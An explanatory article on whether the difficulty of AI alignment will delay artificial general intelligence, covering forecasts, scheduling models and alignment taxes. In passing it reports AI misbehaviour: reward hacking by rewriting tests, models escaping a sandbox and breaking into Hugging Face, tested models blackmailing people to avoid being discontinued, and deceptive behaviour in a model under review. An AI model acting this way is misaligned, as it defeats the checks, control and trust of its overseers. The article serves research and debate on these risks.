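# The alignment problem as a reason to expect artificial general intelligence later

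## AGI, forecasts of its arrival, and the alignment problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could learn an unfamiliar trade, apply what it learned in one field to another, and solve problems it wasn't programmed to solve. Building AGI is the stated goal of several large AI companies. Predictions of its arrival are nearly as old as the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Four polls of experts in 2012 and 2013 produced median dates between 2040 and 2050.

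Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive concerns computing power, data and algorithms, but some concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend and endorse. Some researchers think alignment will be hard and that this will delay AGI. Others expect companies to build AGI whether or not they can align it. Still others think alignment work brings AGI closer, because systems that do what people want are more useful. People in this debate often mean different things by "AGI" and "later", so it helps to clarify these terms before considering the arguments.

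### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a regular forecast by a small research group, uses a stricter definition, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels in 2023, in which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults in a wide range of non-physical tasks and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. AI systems could meet the lowest of these standards years before they meet the highest.

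Definitions also differ in whether the system must only exist, must be affordable, or must be in use across the economy. The AI Futures definition considers only ability, so a single capable system in a laboratory would meet it, however expensive it was to run. The same group also forecasts an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which depends partly on cost. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. OpenAI's definition is ambiguous on this point, since a system might be able to outperform people at most paid work without being employed to do it.

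The gap between the first two dates depends on how fast running costs fall. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold yearly fall, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. If the first AGI cost a thousand times as much to run as the wage of the professional it could replace, it would match that wage after about five years at that rate. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, which could widen the gap.

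Alignment problems can delay the dates when AGI becomes affordable and widely used without delaying the date when it first exists. A company might train a system that passes every test of ability and then discover that it sometimes works around its instructions. AGI would already exist. If the company paid people to check everything the system produced, the work would cost more and AGI would become affordable later. If hospitals and banks refused to give the system access to their records, wide use would be delayed further.

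OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a small example of such a gap, since an ability existed well before most customers could use it. The company slowed the release to add safety testing and kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The concern was Astra's power to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems, which is a separate issue from misalignment.

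### Alignment, capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, whatever its goals. A system can fail because it lacks capability or is erratic, but its failure is one of alignment only when it competently does something other than what people wanted.

An AI system asked to repair a program that fails its automated tests can fail in different ways. A system without the capability never finds the fault, however often it tries. An unreliable system repairs the program on one attempt and breaks it further on the next, under the same instructions. A misaligned system rewrites the tests so that the program passes, and leaves the fault in place. Researchers call this last behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the task as intended.

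An observer may not be able to tell from a single bad result which failure has occurred. Repeated attempts usually help, because an erratic system's mistakes vary while a misaligned system's results tend to err in the same direction. The distinction matters for timelines because the remedies differ. Developers fix inability and erratic performance by making the system better at its work, which they would be doing anyway. That may not fix reward hacking at all, and could make it harder to spot.

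In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) that the AI had done "very creative things" to get out. His interviewer objected that OpenAI had clearly not tested the sandbox well enough. Even if weak security made the escape possible, the models still used their skill for something their developers had not intended.

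The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. A system could therefore become far more capable than people without sharing their goals.

Those who expect a delay usually rely on this thesis, since it implies that alignment takes separate work. But the thesis also allows for an unaligned AGI, so by itself it gives no reason to think that AGI must wait for alignment. An argument for delay needs a further premise about what developers, customers or governments will do.

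### Timelines and the present spread of forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or a named step towards it, will arrive. Forecasters usually give a median year, meaning they think arrival is as likely before that year as after it. A median doesn't show how wide the range is. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and only 80% by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that it arrives later or never. The group's model had given 70% and nearly 90%, but Halstead considered both figures too confident and lowered them.

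The simplest of that group's methods, published in August 2026, shows what goes into such a date. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is *U* now, must reach *U\** for an automated coder, and the excess doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂[(*U\** − 1) / (*U* − 1)] months.

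Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that uplift is 2 at present, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. Kokotajlo also gives something like a lower bound for present uplift, 1.04, taken from a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thinks this figure is biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Changing only the estimate of how much AI helps programmers today, from 2 to 1.04, lengthens the wait to about 44 months and moves the date by two years, to 2030.

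Two other sources cover a wider range of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and published the results in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions, and about 1,800 or 1,900 users have answered each of its two main AGI questions.

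| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
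| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The forecasts in the last two rows are conditional. The Institute defines AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and their median date of 2050 assumes this happens. Together, these forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the median without the condition would be later.

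The 2028 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. An automated coder is a step towards AGI, and a company could have one while its systems were still poor at law or medicine. In January 2026, Lifland's median date for AI at the level of top experts in virtually all cognitive tasks was the beginning of 2035. The April update moved the group's dates for that milestone about a year and a half earlier, which puts Lifland's at around 2033. That standard is at least as demanding as the Institute's, yet the date is about seventeen years earlier, so the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI is advancing.

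Individual forecasts also change. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier after re-examining METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They now estimated that it doubles every four months (Kokotajlo) or four and a half months (Lifland), rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August the group reported that its dates had become slightly earlier again, and made explicit that they assume progress as fast as is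 technically feasible. A delay of a year or two from alignment would be no larger than several of these revisions, so it would be hard to detect in published medians.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Some company leaders think AGI has already arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview published by Kantrowitz (2025) as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without having changed the world that much so far. He proposed that people agree "okay, fine, we built AGIs" and turn to superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, which quotes him at length. He also called the present a "fuzzy period" in which some people think AGI is here and others do not. The remark fits his guess a year earlier, reported by TIME, that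 AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less".

Brockman went a little further at Astra's launch in September 2026. According to Axios, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He was vaguer about the timing in the Stratechery interview, where he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way. He said the threshold might have been crossed with the previous model or with Astra, or might be crossed with the next one.

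Both men sell the systems they are describing, and Android Authority noted that OpenAI as a company has not officially called Astra AGI. Brockman had pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI with human performance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark covers only a specific part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole. The forecasts in the table above were all made after Altman's remark and still place their milestones in the future, though they predate Astra's release.

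If AGI means what Altman means by it, it has already arrived, and future trouble with alignment can't delay it. The question is then whether alignment will delay what comes next, which could be wide use of existing systems, AI at the level of top experts in everything, or superintelligence. Altman suggested that a system would count as superintelligence if it could do a better job as President of the United States or head of a major company than any person, even one with AI to help. A person can evidently believe both that AGI is here and that alignment is slowing what follows it. A few sentences after declaring the AGI era open, Brockman said that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development", though he gave no figure for the time lost and did not separate alignment from the other two.

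### What "delay" means

Delay is the difference between the date AGI arrives and the date it would have arrived if alignment had taken no time. In the hypothetical case, developers have the same chips, money and staff as in the real one, but each new system comes out aligned without extra work. This differs from a case in which developers neglect alignment, which might bring AGI sooner or might produce a series of systems that nobody dares to use.

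A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not show how much the alignment problem delays it, because nobody can observe when AGI would arrive if alignment took no time or effort. One forecaster may predict 2050 only because the necessary ideas seem decades away, while another may predict 2028 but think that AGI would arrive in 2027 without the alignment problem. The size of the delay also depends on whether "arrival" means that AGI exists or that it is in general use. Suppose a company builds an AGI in 2030, but it comes into general use only in 2036 because customers do not trust it. If the company would still have built it in 2030 without the alignment problem, but general use would have begun in 2032, then the problem delayed the AGI's use by four years and did not delay its creation.

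## What the delay claim says, and its four forms

The claim that the alignment problem will make AGI arrive later means that alignment lies on the critical path, which is project managers' term for the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. A task can be hard without delaying the project. Wiring may be the most difficult part of building a house, but it doesn't delay the family's move if the electricians finish before the roofers do.

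### The premises

Every version of the claim needs four premises:

1. Alignment is hard, meaning that it takes a long time.
2. Developers will not have solved it by the time they could otherwise build AGI.
3. Someone whose work or consent AGI depends on cannot, or will not, go on without it.
4. Nobody else goes on instead.

The delay is measured in calendar time. A company can finish a large task sooner by hiring more people, but some steps have to happen one after another, and more money can't shorten this serial time. For example, finding out how a system behaves over six months of use takes six months.

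Whether alignment finishes late depends as much on how soon AGI could be built as on how long alignment takes. Someone who thinks alignment needs another three years and AGI another two has reason to expect a delay, if the other premises hold, while someone who thinks alignment needs twenty and AGI forty does not. People who expect AGI soon therefore have more reason than others to think alignment will be late.

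Late alignment causes a delay only if there is a gate, meaning a rule or practical limit that stops work on a system, or its use, until the system is aligned well enough. Some gates are technical and some are decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), was referring to decisions when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A technical obstacle stops everyone who meets it, so the last premise needs little separate defence. If one company decides to wait, however, its rivals can carry on, and the delay lasts only until the first of them catches up.

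The claim needs all four premises, so it can be unlikely even if each is fairly likely. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%. Some of the people most worried about alignment accept that it is hard and will be solved late, but think no one will wait for a solution, so they expect AGI to arrive unaligned and without a delay.

### Four forms of the claim

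People who agree on the premises may still disagree about how the alignment problem would delay AGI. It could require extra work, limit capability itself, make people distrust the finished system, or lead them to choose to slow down. Each of these affects different dates, which include when AGI first exists, when AI companies begin to use it for their own research, and when it is in wide use. The second date matters because a system that does AI research can make its successors arrive sooner.

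| What holds AGI back | Existence | Use in AI research | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aligned system takes more work to build | Later, if the work comes before or during training | Later | Later |
| Capability stalls without alignment | Later | Later | Later |
| People do not trust the finished system enough to use it | Unchanged | Later, if its own developer distrusts it | Later |
| Developers, governments or AI systems choose to slow down | Later, if the choice covers training | Later, if it covers internal use | Later, if it covers release |

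Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, argued for the first form in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), saying that an aligned system needs extra code and testing and that its builders can't always do things the fastest way. He estimated that a careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cuts every possible corner. Even if he is right, AGI might arrive no later than it would have anyway, because the corner-cutting project might finish first. The extra time delays AGI only if every project capable of building it is careful.

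In the second form, companies have to solve an alignment problem to get the capability they want. If a company's system learns to reward hack during training, by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program, further training makes it better at rewriting tests and it never learns to fix programs. The company then has to solve this problem even if it cares only about sales, and so do its competitors. This is the only form in which a delay to AGI's existence doesn't require anyone to be cautious or to cooperate.

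This form is compatible with the view that alignment work speeds up AGI. The work brings AGI sooner than if nobody did it, but AGI still arrives later than it would if systems came out aligned without that work.

Distrust does not change when the first AGI exists, but it could still slow research considerably. A company that suspected its AI of hiding faults in the code would probably keep its human software engineers, so it would not reach the AI Futures Project's "automated coder" milestone, however skilled the system was. If it had to keep relying on those engineers, the systems that followed would be delayed, which could in turn delay superintelligence.

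However, a long gap between a system's existence and its wide use is weak evidence of distrust, because new technology spreads slowly for ordinary reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, but thought it would take a while to spread through society, so he expected it to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. Firms have to rewrite contracts, connect old software and retrain staff whether or not a system is aligned. Only the extra time caused by misalignment, or by the fear of it, counts as delay here.

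Which date a decision to slow down delays depends on what the decision restricts. A ban on large training runs would delay the creation of AGI. A company that finished training a model but kept its own researchers from using it would delay only the later dates. AI systems could also choose to slow development by declining to help build their successors, but this would delay the first AGI only if companies already depended on them to build it.

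Evidence for one of these forms may be irrelevant to another. If a company spends three extra months retraining a model that works around its instructions, that supports the claim about extra work, but it does not show that a government would forbid the next model or that hospitals would refuse to use this one.

### Early versions

Two decades ago the usual question was whether machines would ever overtake people, and writers who discussed obstacles were thinking mostly of decisions not to build such machines. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued in three steps that there will be AI as intelligent as people, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any person, which he called AI+, and soon after that superintelligence. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from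 using their capacity to create intelligent systems.

Chalmers divided defeaters into situational ones, such as a war or a shortage of resources, and motivational ones. A motivational defeater applies if people could build the next system but do not want to, or if somebody uses law, money or military force to stop them. It could also apply later, if AI+ systems did not want successors, perhaps because people had designed them that way or because the systems saw that successors were against their interests. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, and added that it was "far from obvious that there will be defeaters".

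This resembles the fourth form of the delay claim, but it gives less support to a forecast of later AGI than it appears to. Chalmers was asking what could prevent an outcome over a very long period. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a five-year pause would not have counted against his argument. He also did not tie the disinclination to any technical difficulty. People might hold back because they judged that superintelligence would be bad, even if alignment were easy. He attributed the absence of AI so far to the lack of the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

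Chalmers came closer to the claim about extra work when he asked how people should design such systems. Some constraints on design, he wrote, "have the potential to slow the path to AI or AI+". In the next sentence he gave the main reason to doubt this delay, which is that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead developers to ignore the constraints. He had discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, and their consensus was that the American government would not stop such research, because stopping would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build AI first.

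In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter agreed with Chalmers but was more guarded, calling disinclination "the most (but not very) likely defeater". He thought preventing AGI research would be very difficult but not impossible, and he pointed to the slow international talks on climate change as a sign of how hard it is to resist market forces.

Later the same year, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at an institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). It lists factors that might slow progress towards AI, including an end to the steady improvement of computer chips, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and disinclination. It cites Chalmers and Hutter as thinking disinclination the most likely obstacle, but omits Hutter's qualification, "but not very". A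 reader could wrongly conclude that both men expected people to hold back, when each had said only that disinclination was the most likely thing to stop the process if anything did. The list does not include the difficulty of alignment as a separate item.

### The delay as a scheduling problem

A small model makes it easier to see when a hard alignment problem moves the date of AGI and when it does not. The numbers are an illustration and not estimates. Let *C* be the time until developers can build a system with the abilities of an AGI. Let *A* be the time until alignment research is good enough for such a system. Some alignment work can start only when the system exists, because it consists of testing and correcting that particular system; call the time it takes *w*. If there is a gate, AGI arrives at

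max(*C* + *w*, *A*),

that is, at whichever of the two dates comes later. Without a gate it arrives at *C*. The delay is the difference, which is *w* or *A* − *C*, whichever is greater. With *C* at three years and *w* at nine months, the results are as follows.

| Alignment research takes (*A*) | Gate | AGI arrives after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Yes | 3 years 9 months | 9 months |
| 8 years | Yes | 8 years | 5 years |
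| 2 or 8 years | No | 3 years | None |

In the first row, alignment research takes two years and finishes a year before anyone can build the system, and only the final testing causes a delay. Nothing would change if the research took three years. Beyond three years and nine months, each extra month of research delays AGI by a month. Learning that alignment is harder than we thought can therefore matter a lot for timelines or not at all, depending on whether the research was already expected to take longer than that.

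"Arrives" in this table means that developers may put the system to use. The system exists after three years in every row, though perhaps only on a company's servers, with nobody allowed to run it outside a test. Alignment would postpone the system's existence only if the research had to be finished before training could start. In that case, with *A* at eight years, the system would exist after eight years, and use would begin after nine more months of testing, at eight years and nine months.

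If the gate holds and alignment takes longer than capability, faster capability progress lengthens the delay without bringing AGI any sooner. Suppose better chips cut *C* from three years to one while alignment research still needs eight. AGI still arrives after eight years, but the delay grows from five years to seven because AGI would have arrived two years earlier without the alignment problem. Someone who believes in a firm gate and a very hard alignment problem should therefore hardly change their forecast when a new model breaks a record.

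Few people would be so certain that the gate will hold. Suppose that *A* is eight years and a forecaster gives the gate a 20% chance of holding. The gate would add five years if it held, so the average delay is one year. But AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in three years, so the median forecast is three years, the same as if the forecaster had never thought about alignment. The possibility of delay affects only the later part of the forecast. Published medians therefore may not reflect a considered belief that alignment might cause a long delay.

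With more than one developer, the date depends on the first to pass the gate or ignore it. If a rival without a gate were one year behind, AGI would arrive after four years and the delay would shrink from five years to one.

The model leaves out a lot, including the links between *C* and *A*. The same people and chips may be used for both kinds of research, and a discovery in one may help the other. If capability stalls without alignment, *C* is not fixed, because building the system then includes some of the alignment work.

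### Bottleneck or race

In the scheduling model, AGI is delayed until alignment is solved. Many alignment researchers instead think of capability and alignment as being in a race, where neither delays the other. Capability work reaches the finish when someone builds an AGI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and alignment work does when people know how to align that system. If alignment comes second, the AGI still arrives on schedule and is dangerous.

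If *C* is three years and *A* is eight, a gate delays AGI by five years, while without a gate AGI exists for five years before anyone knows how to align it. Knowing that alignment is five years behind is therefore not enough to tell when AGI will arrive, and two people who agree on the five years may draw opposite conclusions about timelines.

In a race, a careful project that needs a year more than a careless one has to start more than a year ahead to win. In the bottleneck picture, that extra year would be the length of the delay. Alignment also has to stay ahead after the first AGI, because later systems will be more capable and the methods that controlled the first may fail on them.

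Automated research makes the contrast between a gate and a race clearer. Suppose that after two years AI systems begin to do most of the research, and speed up both capability and alignment research fivefold. The remaining capability work then takes about two and a half months instead of one year, and the remaining alignment work takes a little over fourteen months instead of six years. The gap between them falls from five years to one. If there is a gate, the speedup helps, because the delay is now only a year. In a race, alignment still finishes after capability. To finish first, it would have to speed up more than six times as much as capability.

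There is some reason to hope that automating AI research would speed up alignment more than capability. Capability research depends heavily on computing power, which AI researchers can't create, while alignment depends more on ideas. Companies could also assign most of their automated researchers to alignment. But capability research may use so much computing power partly because skilled engineers have been expensive, in which case cheap automated engineers would help it a great deal. And a company that assigned its researchers to alignment would risk falling behind one that did not, since faster capability research produces better AI researchers, who speed it up further.

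People can also build a gate, deliberately making capability wait, because they fear that risk prevention will lose the race. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which capability improves, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* traces Amodei's change of mind to two developments. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He asked for a slowdown rather than a halt, and wrote, in a passage the newspaper quotes, that "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk if people used the time to advance alignment.

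That gives a rough size for a chosen delay, but only part of the delay would be due to alignment. Amodei's reasons for caution also include cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Even a perfectly aligned system could contribute to economic disruption by doing what its owners asked.

Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's reply to Amodei's second essay. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He did not believe that researchers were only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. Some of the disagreement could be about the target, since Lifland was writing about superintelligence and Amodei about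 models at "critical levels of capability", which may come earlier and be easier to align. The rest is about how far behind alignment is. In the example above, where alignment research takes eight years, slowing capability by two years would move AGI from three years away to five, and alignment would still be three years late.

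## The extra time needed to build an aligned system

Yudkowsky estimated the extra time by comparing two projects, and what AI companies have since learned from training language models is relevant to several of his reasons for the estimate.

### Yudkowsky's comparison

Yudkowsky imagined two projects with the same ideas about how to build AGI and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and produces an aligned advanced AI. The other takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on what it can do. He claimed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time than the careless one, or two years more, whichever is less.

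| Careless project takes | Extra time for the careful one, at least | Careful project takes, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year 6 months |
| 3 years | 18 months | 4 years 6 months |
| 6 years | 2 years | 8 years |

The two-year limit applies once the careless project needs more than four years. Two years adds only a third to a six-year project and a tenth to a twenty-year one, so the claim matters most to people who expect AGI soon. Yudkowsky counted from the start of a project, but today's AI companies are years into theirs, so it is unclear how much of the extra time they have already used.

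A 25% chance of success is a low standard, since a project that only just met it would probably fail. A project that wanted better odds would presumably need more time, which is another reason the margin is a minimum.

The careless project builds a superintelligence, which is a later milestone than AGI, while the careful one may build something much more limited. If the careless project reached AGI on the way, the gap between the first unaligned AGI and the first aligned one would be longer than the margin in the table.

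### Whether his reasons fit trained systems

Yudkowsky argued mainly by comparison with other kinds of engineering. He listed demands that usually add at least 50% to development time, such as working correctly the first time in conditions that nobody can test beforehand, never failing catastrophically, and matching complicated details of what a user wants. An aligned AGI would have to meet several of these demands together. He thought a system facing even two of them would usually take at least 50% longer.

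One of his examples was a space probe, which engineers check with great care because they can't repair it after launch. Another was OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, whose developers keep the code small and approve each part of it. He also guessed that surgeons take at least 50% longer to operate on a person than they would to do an equally complicated operation on a large plant, if killing one plant in ten were acceptable.

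These examples support the claim that care takes extra time more strongly than they support the figure of 50%. Yudkowsky gave no measured durations, and some of his comparisons concern money. He noted that NASA has written almost error-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line, but an organisation can spend that much more by hiring many reviewers to work in parallel, without taking a hundred times as long.

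Some of the specific delays he listed have held up better than others, because he pictured a system that people would largely design part by part. He expected careful builders to keep large neural networks out of the parts they most needed to trust, since nobody can easily see how such a network reaches its output. Today's leading AI systems consist almost entirely of large neural networks, which developers train on examples rather than program line by line. If the precaution was unnecessary, one of his delays disappears. Otherwise, a careful project would have to give up the method that made these systems capable, and the extra time could far exceed his minimum.

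Other items carry over well. Yudkowsky expected careful projects to build monitoring tools, have people approve major actions, question the AI at length before using it, and stop work more readily after a surprise. He also suggested using a separate AI to inspect the main one. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes a similar setup in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). One AI agent tries to get a new model to misbehave, for instance by telling the model it will be shut down unless it harms someone, and another AI grades what happens.

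Correcting a trained system can also take less work than adding a feature to a program. In tests, most of the heavily trained models of early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Leike's team responded with some examples of better behaviour, new training tasks, and artificial data for the model that scores answers during training. According to Leike, this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. A programmer might have had to change code in hundreds of places to make a similar correction. But a programmer can read the changed code, whereas the effects of further training have to be discovered by testing, which takes up some of the time saved.

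Yudkowsky also expected identifying human values to be a separate task from making a system intelligent. Language models have turned out better in this respect than he feared. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly a researcher at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that training on human text yields a system that "understands human values fairly innately". Developers therefore have less to teach, but they still have to make the system act on those values, which the orthogonality thesis implies is a separate task.

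### Three alignment taxes

An alignment tax is the performance an aligned system loses, or the extra effort or time it requires, compared with an unaligned one. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which Leike wrote when he worked at OpenAI, separates these three taxes and gives rough figures for them.

An aligned system has a performance tax if it does worse than an unaligned one at some task. Leike suggested measuring the tax by the extra computing needed to make up the loss. Best-of-2 sampling, in which a system produces two answers and keeps the better one, doubles the computing, so the tax is 100%. Leike put the tax at 40% for a system that needs best-of-4 sampling on a tenth of its tasks, but by the convention he used for best-of-2 it is 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.

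The development tax is what a company spends on aligning the system, including researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. Leike's example was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to the original. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model, though he expected companies to put more effort into aligning larger ones.

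The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned well enough to release. OpenAI made InstructGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. It collected requests and example answers, trained GPT-3 on them, and asked people to compare the outputs. It then trained a second model to predict those comparisons, used that model's scores to train GPT-3 further, and ran human evaluations. Most steps need the results of the previous one, so hiring more people can only speed up individual steps. The process took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

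Leike warned that this saving might not last. RLHF relies on people to tell good answers from bad, and models will take on work that people find hard to evaluate. Developers would then need to build and test new methods, such as having AI help the raters, before they could get faster at using them.

Of the three taxes, only time to deployment is measured in calendar time, and it delays the use of a system that already exists in some form. A performance tax mostly raises running costs. If those costs fell fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimated for a fixed workload, a 100% tax would delay the date when a system becomes affordable by six months, and a 30% tax would delay it by about ten weeks. A company willing to pay for the extra computing would lose no time. Leike thought that a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for AI that does alignment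 research, because such a system doesn't have to compete for customers.

A development tax delays AGI only if it takes money, chips or people away from capability work. Suppose a company has a fixed computing budget and spends 20% as much on alignment as on building the model, which is the top of Leike's range. It can afford a given model about seven weeks later than it otherwise could, again assuming costs fall fourfold a year. If investors provide the extra money, there is no delay.

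An alignment method can also be slow to develop but cheap to use. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, expected training AI to have human values to be hard to get right but to add little to the finished system's cost. He therefore separated competition over dates from competition over cost and performance. If the first project to reach some level of ability gained a decisive advantage, a system that was twice as capable and half the price but arrived 100 days late would still lose.

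### How long alignment work takes now

Leike's figures describe models that are now several generations old, and AI companies rarely publish enough detail to update them. Most of what companies have disclosed or journalists have uncovered is about testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the same report, says that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one tester called the change reckless.

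In 2026, Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before it let more of its staff use its model Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Internal use of an early version began on 24 February, and Anthropic (2026) dated its report on the model's alignment risks 7 April, six weeks later. Staff were using the model during those weeks, so that time was not all a delay, but it was useful for alignment. Nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic recorded involved earlier internal versions, and it described the final one as greatly improved, though not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

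GPT-4's six months of testing would equal Yudkowsky's margin for a one-year project. A 24-hour review would add less than 0.3% to such a project. Neither figure measures alignment work alone, because safety testers also check whether a model can help people make weapons. Both figures also leave out the alignment training done before the final tests and the weeks that companies lost in 2026 when they paused training over safety problems.

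A more basic problem with using these figures against Yudkowsky is that they show how long companies chose to spend, whereas he was estimating how long a careful project would need. A company under pressure from competitors may cut its testing from months to days because it has better tools or because it has decided to accept more risk. The tester's complaint suggests that OpenAI's testing got shorter at least partly because the company accepted more risk. Either way the delay is shorter, so the figures are still evidence against a forecast that adds 50% for alignment work, even if Yudkowsky was right about how much time a careful project needs.

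### Research that more staff cannot shorten

Alignment might need more than the time spent on each model. If developers also lack an idea that testing can't supply, they have to wait for someone to think of it. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a toy model to show how this wait could matter more than the total amount of work.

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces for one person each, which can be worked on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. Four people could work on the long pieces while 36 others each completed five short pieces in turn. These 40 people would finish in 25 years, and adding thousands more would not shorten that time.

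Soares used the model to criticise researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by saying it helps alignment even more. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the long pieces. Research that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too little time for them, even if that research also completes the other 900 person-years of work. Soares thought this would be fatal because he did not expect anyone to wait. If developers were made to wait until the alignment work was finished, the delay would be one year.

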